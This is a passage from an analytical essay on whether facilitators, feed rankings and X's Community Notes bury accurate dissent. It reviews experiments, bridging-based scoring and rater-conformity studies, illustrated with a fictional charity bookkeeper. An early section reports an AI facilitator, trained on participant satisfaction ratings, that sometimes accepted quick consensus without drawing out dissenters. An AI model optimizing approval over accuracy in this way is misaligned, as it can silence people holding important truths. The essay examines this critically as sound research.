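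The feedback resembles community metrics. The ratings covered psychological safety, feeling heard, comfort in speaking, friction and productivity. The recorded outcomes were unanimous agreement, a valid deal and the number of messages. None of these ratings or outcomes measured whether the group reached a correct conclusion.

The researchers then tried the finished playbook with 154 new groups. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and the facilitator spoke about 25% less often. People were slightly more comfortable speaking, but how well they felt heard did not clearly change. Of the new groups, 84% agreed on a charity, compared with 88% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not randomly assign groups to the old and new facilitators, so differences between the participants may have affected the results.

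Some of the learned rules would help a dissenter, such as inviting quieter members to speak and asking open questions instead of suggesting an answer. Others could hurt her, such as waiting longer after a controversial claim and not rechecking agreements the group had already made. Liu and colleagues report that the facilitator sometimes accepted a rapid consensus that the judge would have kept probing. If two loyal members quickly agreed that the accounts were fine, the facilitator might never ask the bookkeeper what she had found.

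That is weak evidence of learned suppression. The tasks had no right answer, and no one introduced an accurate warning to see what happened to it. The judge also preferred more probing, so the facilitator may have accepted quick agreement because it learned the judge's preferences imperfectly, rather than because the feedback rewarded quick agreement.

Hidden-profile tasks offer a better test. They give each group member different facts, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a hiring task of this kind to compare two forms of AI facilitation with none in 138 three-person groups, and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an earlier preregistered experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed recent live studies, including that one, and concluded that AI facilitation rarely improves consensus and does not make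 participation more equal, but that people still widely prefer it. A facilitator rewarded for participants' ratings could therefore score well without drawing out the one member who knows something important. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of users' satisfaction, partly because people often prefer validation to conflict.

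## Experiments on social media feeds

A feed's ranking can determine what millions of people see, while a facilitator deals with only a few at a time. Researchers and companies have changed how real feeds rank posts, though none of the experiments in this section separately tracked posts that were accurate but unwelcome. Some measured accuracy indirectly, by testing what users knew about the news or counting posts from unreliable sources. Others measured only how angry the posts were or which political side they favoured.

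### Ranking by engagement or by stated preference

The best evidence that a feed might help a dissenter like the bookkeeper comes from Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. The site's engagement-based ranking amplified anger, and did so more among political posts than overall. The political posts it selected were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in a chronological feed. In 2023 the ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Angry replies count too, so a warning that provokes them might stay near the top of such a feed.

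*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) reports a similar result from a simulation based on French political tweets. Simulated users published messages, read some of what the ranking showed them and shared some of what they read. They were more likely to read negative messages and to share messages close to their own opinion. Rankings designed only to maximize sharing overexposed users to negative content, by up to 300% in some versions. The most toxic users were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% as in the whole population.

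This helps angry people, but not necessarily dissenters. In a simulation like this one, more members read a warning because it is negative, but members who disagree with it are less likely to share it. If members were twice as likely to stop at a negative post, but only a fifth as likely to share a post they disagree with, they would share the bookkeeper's warning 0.4 times as often as a neutral post they agree with. They would share an angry attack on a rival charity twice as often as the neutral post, provided they agreed with it. Neither study recorded whether the angry posts were true, so both are evidence about tone rather than accuracy.

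Twitter's users wanted the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a feed based on stated preferences. Each post scored 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring of about twenty posts, with ties broken at random.

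If a member of the charity's forum says yes to six posts, no to six and is indifferent to eight, her feed contains the six she wants and four of the eight. The bookkeeper's warning has an even chance of appearing if she is indifferent to it, and no chance if she said no to it.

Ranking by stated preferences made the feed less partisan mainly by dropping posts from the reader's political opponents. The network administrator in the formal models also reduced disagreement by separating people who disagree. Milli and colleagues warn that the result might not hold on a real platform, because about half the posts in their small pool were chosen for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The researchers also note that in earlier work on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences had the opposite effect for race and religion, reducing exposure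 to the user's own group.

The researchers avoided most of the problem by breaking ties in the ranking in favour of posts without hostility towards political opponents. This made the feed much less hostile without showing users more from their own side. On the forum, a similar rule would help a calmly worded warning that members don't mind seeing, but not one they have rejected.

### Five alternative rankings during the 2024 election

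Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternative rankings on people who were using Facebook, Reddit and X. They recruited US adults who installed a browser extension, which changed the posts that appeared on their desktop computers. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to a control group with the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives:

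- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they scored well on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic rewarded the same qualities, but also moved items down for fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation, toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations. The replacements could not be strongly partisan, conspiratorial, pessimistic or designed to provoke outrage.
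- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. This approximates bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of the feed, and removed nothing.

The table shows how each ranking changed the results relative to the control group. The first three columns are in standard deviations, the last two are in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

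| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | News knowledge | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
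| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Polarization here means liking one's own party's supporters more than the other party's. The gap between the two ratings shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40, although that change on its own was just short of statistical significance. Time on Reddit fell by 0.20 minutes a day. Time on Facebook, where people averaged about 5.5 minutes a day, fell by roughly 7%, while time on X, where they averaged about three, rose by roughly 11%. A calmer feed therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

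The user-experience column is the closest to a community metric. It combines questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. Only two rankings clearly lowered it, the one that added reliable news and the one that challenged people's stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that negative news can upset people and that being contradicted can be unpleasant. Another possibility is that the added posts, which came from accounts users did not follow, crowded out posts they valued.

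The rankings "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization about equally, but only "Add News" clearly worsened users' experience. A company that wanted less polarization without making users less satisfied would probably choose the ranking that demotes alarm and outrage over the one that supplies reliable news. This supports the first of the four links, that unwelcome truths lower the score, though the news was not necessarily unwelcome and nobody trained a ranking on the satisfaction scores.

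The bookkeeper's post could score poorly under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic even if every figure in it is correct. If it scores 0.9 for reasoning and a total of 0.9 for the other five good qualities, each weighted one-sixth, it gets 0.30 under the version without penalties. If it also scores 0.6 each for fearmongering, scapegoating and moral outrage, and 0.2 each for toxicity and insults, the penalties under the trial's weights total 0.22, leaving 0.08. A friendly post about the picnic could score 0.40 under both versions.

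None of the 15 attributes measures truth. Blaming the treasurer is scapegoating only if someone else took the money, and a classifier can't tell that from the wording of a post. Like the toxicity labels discussed earlier, these scores depend on how a message sounds. The researchers chose the attributes and weights, so any harm to the bookkeeper would come from a rule they wrote rather than from something the ranking had learned.

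#### What users knew about the news

The trial included one test of accuracy. In each survey, people saw five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and judged which were true. One true headline reported that Congress had agreed on temporary funding to avoid a government shutdown, and a false one reported that a court had ruled Google was not an illegal monopoly.

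None of the rankings had a clear effect on these scores. But the standard error for the combined result was 0.046, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.07. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss of knowledge roughly four times as large as the reduction in polarization.

News knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats, though the rise was statistically unclear. The difference between the groups is too large to dismiss easily as chance. However, the headlines changed with each survey, and the researchers appear to assume in their published formula that both groups' scores would otherwise have followed the same trend. If later headlines were easier for Democrats, that could explain part of the difference.

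The quiz also covered top stories, which many people would have heard about elsewhere, so a person could score full marks without seeing a warning that only one user had posted. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. On a forum with $69,000 missing, that increase might make members less likely to check the accounts.

The extension did not change phone feeds. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The participants were scattered among millions of users with normal feeds, so people who write posts had no reason to change what they wrote. If a platform changed everyone's ranking, someone who posts warnings might notice that alarming posts no longer reached anyone and stop writing them.

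### Removing reshares in 2020

An older experiment did find that a change to the feed left people knowing less about the news than a control group. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts, which users pass on from one another, from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook volunteers for three months during the 2020 US election. These volunteers also saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less.

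The rule removed reshares whether or not they were true. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, explains that reshares brought people reliable news and, to a somewhat lesser degree, content from untrustworthy sources, so removing them reduced both. A similar rule on the forum would stop members from passing on both the false story about the treasurer's boat and the bookkeeper's calculations. The volunteers clearly lost knowledge, but it is uncertain whether Facebook users as a whole would, because only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the volunteers used Facebook much more than average.

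Other experiments show that accuracy, tone and polarization can change independently. Iyer also summarizes a companion study in which people saw posts in chronological order. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from some people's feeds. Allcott (2019) describes an experiment in which people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

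| Change | Content from untrustworthy sources | News knowledge or ability to tell true from false | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reshares | Fell | Fell among participants | No clear change |
| Chronological feed | Rose by more than two-thirds | No clear change | No clear change |
| Untrustworthy sources removed | Fell by about 70% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaving Facebook | Not reported | Fell | Fell |

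The chronological feed also contained almost 50% less uncivil content, so a team would have approved it if they judged it by civility but rejected it if they judged it by the reliability of sources. The last row shows that people who left Facebook became less polarized but also less informed, so low polarization can be a misleading sign of health.

Even the second column measures accuracy only roughly, since it counts sources instead of checking individual posts. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chronological-feed study treated every post by a user with two or more reports as untrustworthy. A true warning from such a user would therefore count as untrustworthy.

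Bagchi and colleagues also found that the study's control group used a feed that Facebook had temporarily changed. Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its normal feed around the election, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The researchers estimate that the share of news views going to such sources fell by around 24%. The original study had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one, and a considerable part of that difference may have come from the temporary changes. If the 24% fall applied throughout the study, the normal feed without those changes would have had only about 22% less than the chronological one. The reanalysis did not examine the reshare experiment, but that experiment's control group also used Facebook's normal feed during the election, so its results may not apply to ordinary times either.

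The experiment that removed untrustworthy sources is relevant to the fourth link, between what people see and what they believe. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that it measured ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, in nearly 16,000 users. None changed measurably, even among the users who had seen the most content from these sources, although the estimates for that group are less precise. If removing false content for three months barely affects beliefs, hiding true content might not affect them much either. This may not apply to the charity, though, because its members may have no other way to learn about its missing money, whereas voters hear about national politics through many other channels.

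### How managers can select for a metric

Facebook's tests show how a metric can shape a feed even when no software learns to raise that metric. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that the company called "P(Bad for the World)". Staff asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to consider widely seen posts bad. Staff then trained a model to predict these answers and used it to demote posts in the news feed.

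The first version strongly demoted such posts. It made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of times people opened it, which the company called sessions. An internal summary said the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach." The second version demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

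The model had learned to predict what users would call bad for the world, but not to keep the number of visits up. People did that by comparing two versions and rejecting the one that reduced visits. A team that tests several versions and launches the one with the best figures is applying best-of-N selection to ranking rules instead of answers. A Facebook spokesman told reporters that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no power to make such decisions.

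This process could gradually make warnings less visible. Suppose a charity platform repeatedly tests small changes to its feed and keeps those that raise donations. If five of the changes it keeps each happen to cut the reach of warnings by 20%, warnings end up with about 33% of their original reach (0.8 to the fifth power). Nobody has decided to hide them, and each change may have looked harmless.

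In Facebook's test, however, the effect on accurate dissent is unknown and might have been positive. Users judged whether posts were bad for the world, not whether they were false, so they could have marked down a true report of a theft because theft is bad. The stronger version might therefore have hidden more accurate bad news, in which case Facebook's concern for sessions would have protected that news.

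Roose and colleagues also describe a proposed feature called "correct the record", which would have told users that they had interacted with false news and shown them a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed a wider version because they feared it would disproportionately notify people who had shared false news from right-wing websites. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, disputed this and said the tool had been less effective than hoped. If the two people were right, managers withheld accurate but unwelcome information because of who would receive it, without waiting for a metric to fall.

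Managers also rejected or reversed changes for reasons that outsiders can't easily tell apart. One emergency change after the 2020 election gave more weight to Facebook's quality scores for news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep it, but Rosen said the company had always meant it to be temporary. Bagchi and colleagues cite other employees' claims that the company withdrew the emergency measures to help growth.

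*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, sets out a month-long test of ways to slow the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. The team, part of a group called the "Cohesion pod", planned to measure the effects on inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content", as well as on growth metrics such as sessions. It preferred limits that applied regardless of a post's content, partly because they were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. Such limits don't single out dissenters, but during a riot they would slow a true warning about a dangerous street as much as a false rumour about one.

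## Community Notes: a deployed system that grades its raters by consensus

Community Notes lets volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections to other people's posts. A note resembles the bookkeeper's warning because it tells readers that something they may like or believe is misleading. X publishes the ratings, the history of each note and the code, so researchers can rerun the system and study which notes it hides, which they can't do with most feeds.

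The volunteers, called contributors, rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Until then, only contributors can see it. The decision depends on these ratings rather than on a check of the note's facts.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Until the end of February 2022, the programme counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. A large group of like-minded contributors could therefore get its own notes displayed. The system that replaced this rule uses a form of bridging-based ranking, so one side's approval is no longer enough.

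The software converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then models each one as

rating = μ + h + i + f · g

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- h is the individual rater's leniency.
- i is the note's helpfulness.
- f and g are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

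The software searches for the values of μ, h, i, f and g that best predict the actual ratings, without any information about contributors' politics. Contributors who rate the same notes alike therefore end up with similar positions. X displays a note if its helpfulness, i, reaches about 0.40.

The software also penalizes large values so that a few ratings don't produce extreme estimates. This penalty is five times heavier on μ, h and i than on f and g (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible, and a note gets credit for helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain its approval.

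An invented example shows the effect. It leaves out the penalty, sets μ to 0.2 and gives every rater a leniency of zero. Raters in camp A have a position of 1, and those in camp B have −1.

| Note | Average rating in camp A | Average rating in camp B | Helpfulness (i) | Note's position (g) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by one camp | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Withheld |
| Fairly popular in both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | Displayed |

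For the note that only camp A accepts, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 gives camp A's rating of 1, and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 gives camp B's rating of 0. These equations don't depend on the size of the camps. If nine out of ten raters belonged to camp A, 90% of the ratings would be positive and the old rule would have displayed the note, but the new model would still give it a helpfulness of 0.3.

Bridging therefore protects a minority from one-sided notes by the majority, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto. Suppose the charity's forum used this system and its members were split between loyalists and sceptics. The software would withhold a note that only the sceptics accepted, whether it was a true one about the missing $69,000 or a false one about the treasurer owning a boat.

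X has added other rules to this basic model. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists extra models for particular topics and groups, a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and a requirement that the note's own position be less than 0.5 from the centre. The one-sided note in the example would also fail that last requirement. A note needs at least five ratings to be considered, and its status locks after two weeks (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that once the model has accounted for viewpoint, all raters have equal influence on its estimate of quality. An accountant's opinion of a note about the charity's accounts would count no more than anyone else's.

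The software learns from ratings who disagrees with whom, but its designers chose the threshold for showing a note and required support from both sides. It is trained to predict ratings, not to raise satisfaction or retention. When it hides an accurate note that only one side supports, it is applying the designers' rule, although it learned from the raters which notes have one-sided support.

### Disagreements that one scale misses

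Two people can have the same politics but differ in how far they trust health agencies, official statistics or mainstream news. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single scale captures such differences by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two scales. The main scale ran from left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, and including it improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model.

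They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided contributors politically. Of these, X had published 71.5% of the notes that caused the least disagreement about institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. This doesn't prove that X failed to publish good notes. The two-scale model gave the unpublished notes the same low helpfulness as the one-scale model, so some may have been poor. But the one-scale model loses the information that people at one end of the second scale found these notes helpful. On the charity's forum, members might divide over trust in the treasurer rather than politics, and a political scale would make the bookkeeper's note look merely unpopular.

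In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared the software's single scale with independent measures of political position in 13 countries. Their data included all 1.9 million notes rated by March 2025. They concluded that the design causes too few notes to be displayed on the most divisive posts. A correction of such a post is especially likely to please only one side.

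### How raters gain and lose influence

Community Notes ties its raters' influence to their agreement with final verdicts, a method called consensus-based auditing.

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a score that determines whose ratings count. It is based mainly on the share of a person's ratings that matched a note's final status, with a heavy deduction for approving notes that others widely marked as abusive. If the score is below 0.66, the software leaves out that person's ratings when it scores the notes again. A contributor's 30 eligible ratings would still count if 20 matched (0.67), but not if only 19 did (0.63).

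The other audit controls who may write notes. In September 2022, Twitter began requiring new contributors to earn a Rating Impact score of five before they could write notes. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note later reaches, and falls when a contributor "rates a note opposite the status it later reaches", in the company's words as quoted by Social Media Today. Writers can also lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five end up with Not Helpful status (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing the Auditors*). Bertani and colleagues describe the Rating Impact requirement as still in force in November 2026.

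These audits are milder than they may sound because they leave out notes that never reach a verdict. If the bookkeeper approves a note that one camp rates 1 and the other rates 0, the note remains undecided and her approval does not count against her. Alimohammadi and colleagues put the threshold for a Not Helpful verdict at a helpfulness below −0.05. In the example with μ at 0.2, the two camps' ratings would have to average less than 0.15. A contributor therefore risks little by siding with one camp, and much more by repeatedly disagreeing with both. The bookkeeper would be in the riskier position on a forum where both loyalists and sceptics trusted the accounts.

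### Ratings before and after October 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues studied whether the Rating Impact rule made contributors conform. They reran the algorithm on public data from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022. They use "minority" to mean contributors on the less populated side of the viewpoint scale.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters aligned with the minority | 41.6% | 36.2% |
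| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, among 1,202 established users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The second row shows how closely contributors' ratings followed the match between their own viewpoint and the note's. This fell, as it would if people had started to rate notes by the verdict they expected instead of their own view. The success rate doubled for controversial topics and tripled for other topics, so controversial topics declined only in relative terms. Controversial notes also fell as a share of minority contributors' ratings, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other contributors.

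To explain how the audit could cause such changes, the paper models each contributor's rating as a compromise:

reported rating = ρ × private rating + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that contributors give to their own view. The formula follows if they dislike both misreporting their view and disagreeing with the verdict, and if each dislike grows with the square of the gap between their rating and that view or verdict. Another assumption is that ρ is lower for more controversial notes. A contributor who privately rates a note 0.9 but expects a verdict of 0.2 would report 0.83 if ρ is 0.9, and 0.48 if ρ is 0.4.

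If everyone reports honestly and there are enough ratings, the software recovers each note's true helpfulness, as the model defines it. If people conform, the estimates stay wrong for at least some notes, no matter how many ratings there are. In the two-camp example, camp A loves a note and camp B privately rates it 0, so honest ratings give it a helpfulness of 0.3. If everyone expects a verdict of 1 and ρ is 0.5, camp B reports 0.5, helpfulness rises to 0.55, and X displays the note. The software treats camp B's conformity as agreement with camp A. If everyone instead expects a verdict of 0, camp A reports 0.5 and helpfulness falls to 0.05. A true note in that position would be even further from publication than under honest rating.

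The model also implies that the minority will look smaller than it is, because the software's estimate of a contributor's position combines the true position with a pull towards the majority. Suppose the majority is on the positive side, the true position has a weight of 0.7, and the pull adds 0.15. Someone at −0.2 would appear at +0.01, on the majority's side, while someone at −0.8 would still appear in the minority, at −0.41. The software might therefore record fewer dissenters even if nobody had changed their mind.

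### Did the rule cause the change?

The model assumes that contributors conform, so it can't show that they did, and several other things changed at about the same time:

- In September 2022, Twitter began admitting 1,000 new contributors a week to a programme of about 15,000, and showing notes to half of its US users, according to Gizmodo's *Twitter Is Expanding Its Birdwatch Community Debunking System*.
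- The programme relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around the time of the new rule, as Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.
- Elon Musk bought the company in late October. In the days that followed, contributors wrote an average of 131 notes a day, up from 41, according to Mahadevan and Smalley (2022).
- Soon afterwards, the company changed its scoring to catch more low-quality notes, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved 'Community Notes'* reports.

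The relaxed definition could explain why the success rate rose for both kinds of topic. It could also explain the larger rise for uncontroversial topics, if more of those notes had narrowly missed the old standard.

Newcomers could have changed the balance between the camps without anyone conforming. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore compared established contributors with those who joined after October 1, and found that the established ones moved further towards the majority. But the September rule applied only to new contributors until December, when the company extended it to everyone, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Established contributors therefore did not have to earn the right to write notes for much of the period when their ratings were changing. Some may have anticipated the extension or cared about their scores anyway, but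 the timing weakens the case that this rule changed their behaviour.

Another possible explanation for the weaker correlation is that an influx of new notes and raters made the software's estimates of viewpoint noisier. Noisier estimates would match people's ratings less closely even if nobody rated differently. The software's predictions did become much less accurate, even for ratings it had used to make its estimates.

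Finally, nobody checked whether the minority had been right. Its members may have been giving independent, accurate assessments that the audit discouraged. They may also have been rejecting accurate corrections of posts by their own side, in which case moving towards the majority improved the verdicts. The study is evidence that dissent declined after October 2022, plausibly because of conformity, but not that accurate dissent declined. Alimohammadi and colleagues nonetheless propose judging raters by their consistency rather than their agreement with the verdict.

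### Less polarization: better judgement or conformity?

Bertani and colleagues interpret a similar trend as positive. They compared the periods before and after the switch from majority voting to bridging (July 2021 to February 2022 and March to September 2022). After the switch, contributors and notes were less sharply divided into two camps on the viewpoint scale. This was also true of contributors who rated notes in both periods, so newcomers alone can't explain the change.

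The researchers also mapped who rated whose notes good or bad. A measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors disagreed more often, though less along party lines, so they don't seem to have simply learned to agree with everything.

The rise in unhelpful ratings could still involve a kind of conformity. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors may have rated more notes as unhelpful because pointing out an obvious flaw is an easy way to match the final verdict and earn Rating Impact. But Twitter introduced Rating Impact only in September 2022, the last month of their study, so it can't explain much of the rise.

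Better judgement should produce better notes, so the researchers also asked people outside the programme to assess 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes, a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The algorithm's own estimate of helpfulness did not clearly change either. The results therefore don't establish whether the notes improved.

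The two papers can both be right, since one study ends where the other's "after" period begins. Bridging may have encouraged contributors to look past party loyalty, and auditing may later have encouraged them to guess the verdict. Either change would make ratings less polarized. Researchers could tell them apart by tracking the same contributors' ratings of notes whose accuracy an expert had established. Where the crowd and the expert disagreed, ratings would move towards the expert's finding if contributors were judging better, and towards the crowd's verdict if they were conforming.

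### Simulations of hidden notes

Researchers rarely know which real notes deserved to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) by inventing notes with a known helpfulness and running X's published code on simulated ratings. Their main measure is the suppression rate, the share of helpful notes that the system fails to publish.

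A system can look accurate overall and still have a high suppression rate. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes, of which 200 are helpful, and the software publishes 120 of those and 30 unhelpful ones. It classifies 89% of the notes correctly, and only 9% of the unpublished notes are helpful, but it has suppressed 40% of the helpful notes.

When each of 2,000 simulated raters rated every one of 2,000 notes, the suppression rate was only 1.3%. Real contributors rate a tiny fraction of notes, so Truong and colleagues then used 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as they are on X. The suppression rate rose above 40% in every scenario for raters' biases, and above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. Even in the mildest condition, without polarization or a preference for rating one's own side's notes, they put it at 30% to 40%. Sparse ratings therefore seem to cause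 much of the suppression even without any bias against unwelcome truths.

The researchers also added hostile raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When these made up about 12% of all raters, the system published none of the genuinely helpful notes. The consensus-based audit is meant to remove such raters, and it mostly did while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to shift the consensus, their ratings matched the verdicts and they passed the audit. In simulations where hostile raters targeted only one side's notes, the other side's notes were largely unaffected.

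X has since begun treating ratings from contributors it detects coordinating as if they came from one person, according to Social Media Today. This may not help against hostile raters who act independently, as in the 12% result. The simulations assume that each note has a single true helpfulness and that one number describes each rater's bias, so their percentages estimate how the algorithm behaves under those assumptions, not how many true notes X hides.

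In the real data studied in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of contributors gave roughly 80% of the ratings, and the most active were more politically polarized than the rest. Rerunning the algorithm without some of these contributors changed which notes appeared. A few dozen people could affect whether many notes reached the public. Whether a warning is shown on such a system may therefore depend more on who rates most often than on what the community thinks.

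### Accurate notes that the public never saw

*Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, looked at misleading posts about the US election for which contributors had written accurate notes. X had not displayed the notes to the public on 74% of those posts. The posts included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen and that Democrats were importing illegal voters.

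This evidence is more direct than the ratings studies because someone assessed whether the notes were accurate. It shows that many accurate corrections stay hidden, but not that accuracy counts against them. Truong and colleagues cite research in which 13.55% of posts with a proposed note received one rated Helpful. For the election posts with accurate notes, the figure was about 26%. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different periods and subjects, and prominent election posts probably attract more ratings. Still, it suggests that accurate notes may be more likely than notes in general to be rated Helpful, though most are not.

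The count also doesn't show why each note failed. Some probably had too few ratings, while others may have appealed to only one side. A campaign group chose the posts and judged the notes, so the percentage may not apply to other topics. A note can also be accurate without addressing what makes the post misleading.

### Notes that disappear after display

A displayed note can later disappear because contributors continue to rate it. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics and from posts by accounts with many followers.

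The number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note was displayed. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's writer then rated it more favourably, while those who usually disagreed rated it less favourably, especially if the note later stopped being displayed. These opponents gave only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around display, but they can matter more than a larger group of supporters because bridging depends on support from people who disagree.

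Chuai and colleagues estimated the opponents' effect by rerunning the algorithm without the opponents' ratings. Estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up. The researchers take this as evidence that polarized rating, rather than poor quality, explains much of the disappearance. However, some increase was expected because removing negative ratings tends to improve a note's score. The opponents may also have noticed real errors.

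Source quality is a better clue to accuracy, and opponents became clearly more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. This makes it less likely that they were only marking down badly sourced notes, although a note can misuse a good source.

The Columbia Journalism Review reported a case that suggests some of this rating is organized. A contributor's note corrected an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy's drug use and became visible within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its Helpful status about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and one other. These appeals show that people try to use the rating system to hide corrections they dislike, though the sequence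 in the Kennedy case doesn't prove that the appeal caused the note's removal.

### What displayed notes achieve

The case for bridging is that the notes it does display seem to work. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts when a note appears within 12 hours, and that people trust community notes more than the platform's misinformation labels. Truong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found published notes to be generally accurate. Making it easier for one camp to publish notes would release more true warnings, but it might also release more false ones and reduce trust in the notes.

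Much of the benefit depends on speed. Notes that take more than about 48 hours to appear reduce reposts by less than 10%. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average delay of 65.7 hours between a post and its published note, while another analysis cited by Truong and colleagues put the average at 26 hours. An accurate note can therefore gain support from both camps and still appear after most people have seen the post.

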